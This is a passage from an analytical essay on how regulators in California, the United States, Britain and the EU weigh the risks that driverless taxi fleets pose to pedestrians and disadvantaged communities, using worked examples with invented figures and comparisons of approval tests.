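- improving transport options for all, particularly in disadvantaged and low-income communities
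- reducing greenhouse gases and air pollution, particularly in disadvantaged communities

The safety goal mentions only passengers. Disadvantaged communities appear as places that should receive rides and cleaner air, but not as places where the cars might hit people. California identifies these communities mainly with CalEnviroScreen, a mapping tool that scores pollution, health and social conditions. It counts traffic as a source of pollution but does not measure pedestrian injuries, so a neighbourhood with clean air may not qualify as disadvantaged even if its roads are deadly.

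The companies have to file quarterly reports, which under the decision that CPUC proposed in 2020 cover where trips begin and end, how many accessible rides each company offers, how well it serves disadvantaged communities, and how far its cars drive while waiting, on the way to a pick-up and with a passenger. An opinion piece from Streetsblog SF (2020) called the commitment to equity "perhaps rhetorical", because CPUC set no specific targets for accessibility. The larger omission for bystanders is the route, since a list of pick-ups and drop-offs doesn't show which streets the empty cars use in between.

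With that information, a regulator could compare a district's share of the driving with its share of the service:

burden ratio = share of the fleet's miles driven in the district / share of its trips that start there

If a district has 10% of the miles and 2% of the pick-ups, the ratio is 5. Such a district may lie between a depot and a richer neighbourhood. A high ratio can help the regulator decide which districts to examine, but it doesn't prove that anyone has been wronged, because the cars may have replaced dangerous drivers on the same road.

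In an unregulated market, driverless taxi companies have good reason to serve people who already have other ways to travel. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) warns that their fleets will gather in dense city centres, where demand is high and public transport is already good. There they would compete with buses and trains, which people on low incomes depend on more than anyone else. A different outcome is possible. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) modelled Chicago with shared driverless vehicles and redesigned bus and train routes. In the model, access improved overall even when the planners ignored equity, with large gains in richer suburbs that had almost no public transport before. When equity was one of the aims, the lowest-income groups gained more than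 the higher-income ones.

Better service doesn't necessarily make a district's streets safer. Suppose the fleet drives two miles for every mile that a passenger travels, roughly as in California, and that its cars are k times as safe per mile for pedestrians as human drivers. Pedestrian injuries then fall only if

share of passenger miles that replace human driving > 2 / k

With Waymo's benchmark, k is about 13, and the share of travel that must replace human driving, including taxis, is 15%. With IIHS's lower regional rate, k is about 3.3 and the required share is 61%. Many households in poor districts have no car, so more of the rides there would replace a bus trip or a walk. Koopman and Widen add that lost fares could weaken public transport, which is much safer than driving. A rule that made companies serve poor districts could therefore give residents more rides but, on the less favourable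 figures, make their streets more dangerous. A regulator should ask riders how they would otherwise have travelled before assuming that both access and safety will improve.

### Who has a say

CPUC required companies in its pilot programmes to get each passenger's explicit consent (Streetsblog California, 2020). Residents along the route had only the ordinary chance to comment on a state agency's proceedings. When the state let Waymo start commercial service in San Francisco without limits on area, hours or fleet size, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, asked for a rehearing. The people of Memphis were in a similar position because another government made the decision.

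Residents also need facts, but companies can ask CPUC to keep parts of their quarterly reports confidential and can replace that data with "REDACTED", according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. Platform Aeronaut, an independent tracker of the filings, warns that whole tables may be missing while officials review these requests. Some secrecy protects passengers, because a list of exact pick-up points could reveal where somebody lives. Fleet-wide mileage by street and hour carries much less of that risk.

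A hearing can also reveal risks that are missing from the data. Crash reports would not have recorded that a delivery robot was blocking the kerb ramp Emily Ackerman needed, but a wheelchair user could have warned the company that this would happen. Organisers have to make it possible for such people to attend, because an evening meeting in English at a town hall will mostly attract residents who have free evenings and speak good English.

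### Pollution stays, fleets move

Environmental justice law developed around facilities that stay in one place. A landfill or power plant adds to its neighbours' existing burdens for decades, and few neighbours would be worse off if it were built elsewhere. A robotaxi fleet can leave a street overnight, and its arrival may make the street safer. These differences matter most for New Jersey's central test.

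In a hypothetical city, human drivers injure 20 pedestrians a year for every 10,000 residents in a poor district, and 8 elsewhere. Robotaxis 13 times as safe as those drivers could then replace half of the human driving, mile for mile.

| | Poor district | Rest of the city | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Robotaxis replace half the driving everywhere | 10.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
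| Robotaxis stay out of the poor district | 20 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| As above, but empty cars circle in the poor district | 20.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

*Pedestrian injuries a year per 10,000 residents, with invented starting figures. In the last row the empty cars drive half as many miles as the district's human drivers.*

Taken literally, New Jersey's test would forbid the deployment in the second row, even though it is the best option for the poor district. The district's streets would still be more dangerous than streets elsewhere, and the robotaxis would contribute by causing about 0.8 of the 10.8 injuries. But refusing the permit would leave 20 people injured instead of 10.8. The second row still isn't fully fair, because the district would remain two and a half times as dangerous as the rest of the city.

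The last two rows also suggest that being left out can harm a district more than being driven through. The empty cars add 0.8 injuries, while the service would have prevented 9.2. On IIHS's less favourable rate, the figures are about 3 and 7. This assumes that rides in the district would replace driving, which is least certain where few people own cars, and that the cars are equally safe around everyone. With a prototype that nobody has shown to be safe, being driven through could easily be the greater harm, and testing mainly in poor districts would then be much closer to dumping waste there.

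### Which tools still work

New Jersey's comparison between communities is still useful if applied to the change in risk instead of the level. The regulator would ask whether pedestrians in an overburdened district end up less safe than before, or gain much less than people elsewhere. Under this test, the regulator would allow the second row of the table, question the third and reject the fourth.

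The wording of the exception is worth copying because it closes the loophole in Hansson's rule about fair exchanges of risk by limiting the exception to a public interest in the affected community itself. A robotaxi company could satisfy it with evidence that fewer local people would be injured, but not with shorter journeys for riders across town.

Impact statements and hearings would work well for driverless fleets. Before entering a district, an operator could publish a map of expected miles by street, with and without passengers, marking the schools, clinics and bus stops along the way. Because a fleet can change its routes at any time, the regulator would need to compare the forecast with actual mileage every quarter and hold another hearing if the two differed by much. Correcting a mistake would also be far cheaper than with a power plant, because the regulator could order the cars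 off a street without shutting down the fleet.

Outright refusal fits best for the parts of the system that stay in one place. Depots, charging yards and regular test routes bring traffic to the same people every day, and a company can usually put them somewhere else. For the fleet as a whole, conditions such as a lower speed or a limit on empty cars make more sense, much as New Jersey attaches conditions to existing plants.

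The Memphis case relies on a provision of the Clean Air Act that predates environmental justice law. It lets private citizens sue a polluter who breaks the rules, without waiting for a regulator to act or proving that the fumes made them ill. Stan reports that the judge rejected xAI's argument that such suits are unconstitutional, and that penalties can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. American vehicle safety law gives pedestrians no such right. They can petition NHTSA, as someone did over Tesla's robotaxis in school zones, or sue for damages once a car has injured them. A state could let residents sue when a fleet breaks a condition of its permit, even if nobody on their streets has been hurt yet.

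## How approval decisions weigh bystanders

Residents can enforce the conditions of a permit only where a company needs one. US federal law doesn't require official approval before a driverless car goes on sale, although some states require a permit before it operates. Great Britain and the EU require approval first. The systems also differ in what a company must show about people outside the car and whether anyone consults those people.

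### Certification by the manufacturer in the United States

NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The agency can check compliance afterwards. Most of the standards concern equipment and crash protection. None yet tests how an automated driving system behaves in ordinary traffic, and the pedestrian braking tests in FMVSS 127 are not due to apply until 2029.

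On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few Cybercab robotaxis into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that it had certified them. The cars have no permanently attached brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. It covers an estimated 1,000 cars and will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some federal safety standards don't apply to them (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains no information.

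Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox, a Tesla rival owned by Amazon, petitioned NHTSA instead of certifying its own car and got approval in July. NHTSA normally opens such petitions to public comment, so pedestrians' groups can object before the cars are in service. They have no such opportunity when a manufacturer certifies its own car. Neither route requires the company to show how well its car detects a child or a wheelchair user.

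NHTSA plans to fill part of this gap. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles and tests to measure them. He wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency will first ask the public and industry for comments, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. This goal favours a few repeatable tests, which is also why FMVSS 127 has only two pedestrian dummies.

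### California's permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and deploy driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits them to carry passengers. The DMV announced new rules in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The CPUC's requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

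A company must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that each phase of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for cars, and that applicants must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The mileage alone shows very little about the risk to pedestrians, because even a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would probably injure none over 50,000 miles. Bystanders' protection therefore depends on what the DMV requires in the safety case.

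The new rules also let police cite a company when its car commits a moving violation, and give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency crews. According to Awan (2026, *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability*), the rules followed a long public comment process. Cities can comment too, but they have no veto. In July 2026, San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

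### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport will be guided by a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The statement's aims, set by the Act, are for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer overall.

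The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June, contains ten draft principles. Under the seventh, vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly vulnerable ones, and it names children, older adults and disabled people as well as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Under the sixth, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government goes further in its explanation, stating that an overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. Because of the word "disproportionate", a company could argue that a small increase in risk for pedestrians is acceptable if passengers gain enough. Deleting the word would make the principle match the explanation.

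The tenth principle requires any comparison with human drivers to use sober, attentive and law-abiding drivers in similar places and circumstances. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, so the draft relies on tests of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Officials assume that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. This assumption is plausible but untested. The two Honda and Mazda models failed to slow for reflective strips, which shows that its accuracy may depend heavily on which pedestrians the tests include.

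The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. It decided against one because British trials are too small to produce statistically meaningful results, local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late for an approval decision. These are fair reasons not to require a crash rate before launch, but weaker reasons to have no target for the yearly report on fleet performance that the Act requires.

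Bystanders' organisations have a stronger formal role here than in the other systems. Lightwood (2026) says in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the Act requires the government to consult groups representing road users and road safety as well as the industry. Consultation was due to run until September 2026, and Parliament should receive the final statement of safety principles in 2027. These groups have already had some influence. Geffen, writing as policy director of the charity Cycling UK in *Self-driving vehicles*, recounts that the charity warned the Law Commission, the official body for law reform, that making passengers safer could put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The commission then recommended that the government consider how approvals affect equality. But the government has not settled the details of individual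 approvals, so it isn't clear whether residents will have a say when a particular fleet comes to their city.

### European and UN rules

The EU also requires approval before a vehicle goes on sale. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) examines UN Regulation 157, for cars that may ask a driver to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated ones. Both regulations require manufacturers to show that their systems are free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users, and both define unreasonable risk as an overall level higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Risk to people outside the car therefore counts, but the definition doesn't clearly require manufacturers to compare it separately.

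A broader UN regulation for automated driving would also require a safety case, checks on the company's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service. In June 2026 the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027, if adopted. The public can comment on draft EU rules, but approval of a particular vehicle is largely a technical matter between the manufacturer and a national authority, and the people who will encounter the vehicle on the street get no hearing.

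| | What a developer must show about people outside the car | Who decides | Bystanders' say | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | That the car meets vehicle standards, with none yet for behaviour in traffic | The manufacturer; NHTSA checks afterwards | Comments on rules and petitions | Behaviour standards planned by January 2029 |
| California | A safety case and a record of staged testing | DMV, and CPUC for passenger service | Comments on rules and in CPUC proceedings | New DMV rules since April 2026 |
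| Great Britain | Behaviour at least as safe as a careful and competent driver's, with no disproportionate increase in risk for any group (draft) | Secretary of State for Transport | Compulsory consultation on the principles | Final principles due in Parliament in 2027 |
| EU and UN | Overall risk no higher than with a careful human driver | National approval authorities | Comments on draft EU rules | Current rules in force; broader UN rules possible in early 2027 |

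*Approval rules for driverless vehicles, as of early December 2026 or the latest official announcement.*

### How Waymo decides to release its software

All of these rules leave the developer to work out much of what "safe enough" means. Waymo has published more about this than most companies. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases a major software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the criteria in detail. Five of the twelve matter most for bystanders.

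| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Simulated or staged conflicts that another road user starts | A model of an unimpaired driver watching the road |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Human crash rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that vary with the context |
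| Road rules | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Impeded progress | Bad stops, stranded cars and delays to others | Target rates |

*The other seven cover system hazards, cybersecurity, verification, severe crashes, software bugs, risk management and monitoring in the field.*

Waymo sets separate minimum scores for groups of collision-avoidance scenarios, each involving either other vehicles or vulnerable road users, so good results with cars can't offset bad results with pedestrians at that stage. The criterion for vulnerable road users then combines the evidence about them from all the other criteria. This is a safeguard against ignoring pedestrians, but it is a qualitative judgement about a broad category. The published description includes no requirement for a separate result for children or wheelchair users.

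Waymo also did not publish the targets alongside these criteria. The company weighs all twelve together and gives none formal priority, although single events have blocked releases. The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. Everyone in this process works for the company, including the reviewers who check it for bias. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will eventually need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but don't mention a role for the people exposed to the risk.

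The board can also limit a release instead of rejecting it. It can introduce new software to part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in cities where it is less sure of the car. A regulator could copy these methods without having to judge the software.

### Two invented systems and the tests that approve them

Suppose human drivers in one country kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 walking or cycling. Two companies each offer a system that would replace all human driving there. For simplicity, assume officials know exactly how many people each system would kill and how many would die if every human drove carefully.

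| Who is driving | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers now | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| System A | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| System B | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Careful human drivers | 48 | 12 | 60 |

*Deaths a year, all invented.*

Compared with human drivers, System A saves 54 people in vehicles but kills four more pedestrians and cyclists. System B cuts deaths by 30% in both groups. Someone who only walks would be 20% more likely to be killed in a crash under A and 30% less likely under B.

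Under the simplest test, a regulator approves any system that does less harm than human drivers do. A German government ethics commission proposed this test in 2017 under the name "positive balance of risks". Both systems pass, and a regulator who could choose only one would choose A.

*Absence of unreasonable risk* is harder to apply. The automotive standard ISO 26262, as Koopman and Widen quote it, calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". That wording can support a complaint about who bears a risk, but it doesn't settle it. Engineers usually apply the standard to one hazard at a time, and it doesn't explicitly require them to add the hazards up. NHTSA likewise looks for specific defects. If A's four extra deaths came from a slight weakness in many situations rather than a single fault, the agency would struggle to order a recall.

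The European definition gives a clearer answer. If officials compare total deaths with the 60 that careful drivers would cause, A passes with 50 and B fails with 70. The country would then approve the system that is more dangerous for pedestrians and refuse the one that is safer for everybody than present traffic. If officials compare each group separately, both systems fail, because careful drivers would kill only 12 pedestrians and cyclists.

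Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a system should do less harm overall, but they add five more conditions:

- It should not transfer risk, on balance, to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It should almost never drive negligently, and it should drive defensively when others make mistakes.
- The company should follow the industry's own safety standards.
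- Each kind of behaviour should be free of unreasonable risk, or as safe as is reasonably practicable.
- The company should deal with ethical concerns, including openness, accountability and not using a test driver to absorb the blame.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths overall than now | Approve | Approve |
| No more deaths overall than with careful drivers | Approve | Refuse |
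| No more deaths in either group than with careful drivers | Refuse | Refuse |
| No more deaths in either group than now | Refuse | Approve |
| Koopman and Widen's six conditions | Refuse | Approve if it meets the other conditions |

*How each test treats the two systems.*

The British draft could support either approving or rejecting A. A is safer overall than the careful driver, but the draft's principles on groups and vulnerable road users count against approval. The Secretary of State would have to decide whether a 20% increase for pedestrians and cyclists is "disproportionate".

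Geffen thought a real system would quite likely behave like A. He expected driverless cars to learn to avoid other vehicles well before they could predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, who often rely on eye contact and hand signals. Waymo's results don't fit that prediction, because its estimated reduction in injuries is largest for pedestrians. But a company with fewer sensors or less experience could produce a system like A, so the test is worth having even if Waymo would pass it.

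### Negligent driving and like-for-like comparisons

Under the condition on negligence, Koopman and Widen would refuse system B despite its better record if all 14 pedestrians and cyclists it killed died because it ran red lights. They point out that courts judge human drivers by what they did in the particular case, so someone who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

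One objection is that breaking a traffic rule sometimes prevents crashes. For example, a car that rolls slowly through stop signs at empty intersections might avoid being hit from behind. Koopman and Widen answer that companies should ask lawmakers to change a bad rule instead of deciding for themselves which rules to follow. That seems right where pedestrians rely on the rule. A child who gets off a school bus trusts traffic to stop, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses even while the fleet's overall injury record was excellent.

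Koopman and Widen would count crashes in which the other party was mostly to blame. Otherwise a fleet that brakes without warning could cause twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and still have a perfect record. They want the system to have fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than human drivers.

Koopman and Widen also warn against crediting software with safety gains that come from other equipment. Suppose driverless cars kill 10% fewer people than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking. The automated driving might still make those cars more dangerous than they would be with a human driver. They cite some evidence from a study in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

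### When delay costs bystanders' lives

The case for the overall test is strongest for a system like B. Each year that a regulator refuses it, 30 more people die, six of them on foot or on a bicycle. Some pedestrians therefore die while the regulator waits for a system that meets the careful driver's standard of 60 deaths, though the regulator may believe that this standard protects them. The think-tank researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that a system only 10% safer than human drivers would justify deployment. The British government used a similar argument this year when it decided not to require systems to be safer than a careful and competent driver.

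Defenders of A can also argue that many of the 54 people it saves in vehicles may be bystanders too, since they were in other people's cars and never agreed to share the road with it. If half of them were, A would save 27 bystanders in vehicles, but four more outside vehicles would die. A rule that counts only pedestrians and cyclists would leave out those 27.

Early deployment could eventually help pedestrians as well, if the company learns from it. Suppose experience on the road lets the company cut deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 10 a year after three years, while reaching that level on test tracks would take six. Over those six years,

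launch now: 3 × 24 + 3 × 10 = 102 deaths

wait: 6 × 20 = 120 deaths

Launching now therefore saves 18 pedestrians and cyclists, besides everyone it saves in vehicles.

However, the result depends heavily on the forecast of how long the improvement will take. If it took more than about four years and three months, launching early would kill more pedestrians and cyclists than waiting, and the company has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its own progress. Even if the forecast is right, the people who die in the first three years are not the people who benefit later, which is why Koopman and Widen treat early deployment as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones.

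Officials also don't know the figures in the example when they decide. Koopman and Widen put the human rate at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. If a fifth of those killed in Britain were walking or cycling, as in the example, human drivers would cause one such death about every 960 million miles. No company will have driven that far in Britain before it applies for approval, so it has to base any claim that its system is B rather than A on injuries, close calls, tests and experience abroad. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that a good record may not last, because a software update or a move to a new area can introduce a serious new problem.

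The delay argument also assumes that the only choices are full approval and a ban. I think it succeeds for B, because refusing a system that makes every group safer is hard to defend unless something better is nearly ready. It fails for A as long as a regulator can approve B instead, or can limit A to places where it helps people in vehicles without endangering people outside them. If neither were possible, the 54 lives would be a very strong reason to approve A, and a strict ban on increasing any group's risk would be hard to justify.

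### Starting on motorways

Cycling UK proposed such a limit. Geffen suggested allowing self-driving vehicles, particularly lorries, on motorways first. Lorries would stop at depots on the edge of town, and smaller vehicles, including cargo bikes, would take the goods the rest of the way. Self-driving vehicles would not be allowed on ordinary streets until they dealt with pedestrians and cyclists better than human drivers do, which he thought might take decades or never happen.

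How many fewer lives A would save if it were limited to motorways depends on how many people die there. If 10 of the 80 deaths in vehicles and none of the 20 others happened on motorways, the limited A would save about seven people a year instead of 54. The limit would also avoid the four extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The same limit would be a mistake for B, because B would no longer save any of the six pedestrians and cyclists it otherwise could.

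Motorways also have bystanders, such as road workers who spend whole shifts there and drivers who get out of broken-down cars. Claims Journal reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. A pedestrian hit at 70 mph is much more likely to die than one hit at 20. A motorway permit would therefore need its own tests with road workers and stranded drivers.

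### Staged permits and monitoring by group

A regulator can also limit the number of vehicles. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would cap each operator at 200 vehicles and set a deadline for wheelchair-accessible ones. It followed a ten-hour hearing in July 2026 at which more than 80 people and organisations testified (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). If each car drove 75,000 miles a year, roughly as Waymo's do, 200 cars would cover 15 million miles a year. By Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, people driving that distance would injure about five pedestrians, so even a fleet twice as dangerous would injure only about five more.

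The same cap slows evidence collection. Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting a real increase.

| True change in pedestrian injuries | Injuries expected at the human rate before the regulator would notice | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 10 | 29 million |
| Up by 20%, as in system A | 165 | 480 million |

*Based on Poisson counts and Waymo's benchmark of 93 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles.*

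The regulator would need nearly two years to detect that a capped fleet was twice as dangerous as human drivers, and 32 years to detect an increase like A's. It would do better to raise the cap in steps as evidence comes in, and to use close calls as an early warning. A fleet with a record as good as Waymo's would pass quickly, because an injury rate far below the human one can be detected much sooner than a small difference.

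Monitoring by group takes even longer. If a tenth of injured pedestrians are children, detecting a doubling of their risk takes 290 million miles. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Koopman and Widen name about ten groups that a system might endanger, including road workers, older people, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing. If each group has a 5% false alarm rate and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will look worse off when none is. A sensible regulator would therefore name the groups in advance and treat a bad result as a reason for closer tests, not for automatically withdrawing the permit.

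Such a system needs mileage as well as crash counts. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that federal crash reports don't include mileage. Britain is better placed because the Act lets the government demand data and requires a yearly report on the fleet. The government is still developing the measures for that report, so it could include separate results for pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people from the first year.

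### Compensation without proof of fault

These conditions don't help a pedestrian whom a car has already injured. In Britain, a 2018 act makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. But Geffen points out that the injured person may still have to prove that the vehicle caused the accident and that the software was in control. The company holds the sensor data and has a strong reason not to reveal a fault in its product, while the pedestrian may not remember the crash.

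Cycling UK wants *presumed liability*, under which the insurer pays unless it can prove that the victim was at least partly to blame. This helps people who lack evidence, but Elaine Herzberg's family might still have received less because she crossed illegally. They would be paid regardless if compensation didn't require proof of fault. Koopman and Widen would also let victims sue the manufacturer for ordinary negligence, as they could sue a careless human driver, because this costs less than proving that the software was defective.

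Paying every injured pedestrian would cost a safe company very little. At $500,000 per person, the figure used for Rosa, Waymo would have paid $3.5 million for its seven crashes that injured pedestrians, or about 1.3 cents a mile. This assumes one person was injured in each crash. A company whose cars injured pedestrians as often as human drivers do would pay about 17 cents a mile.
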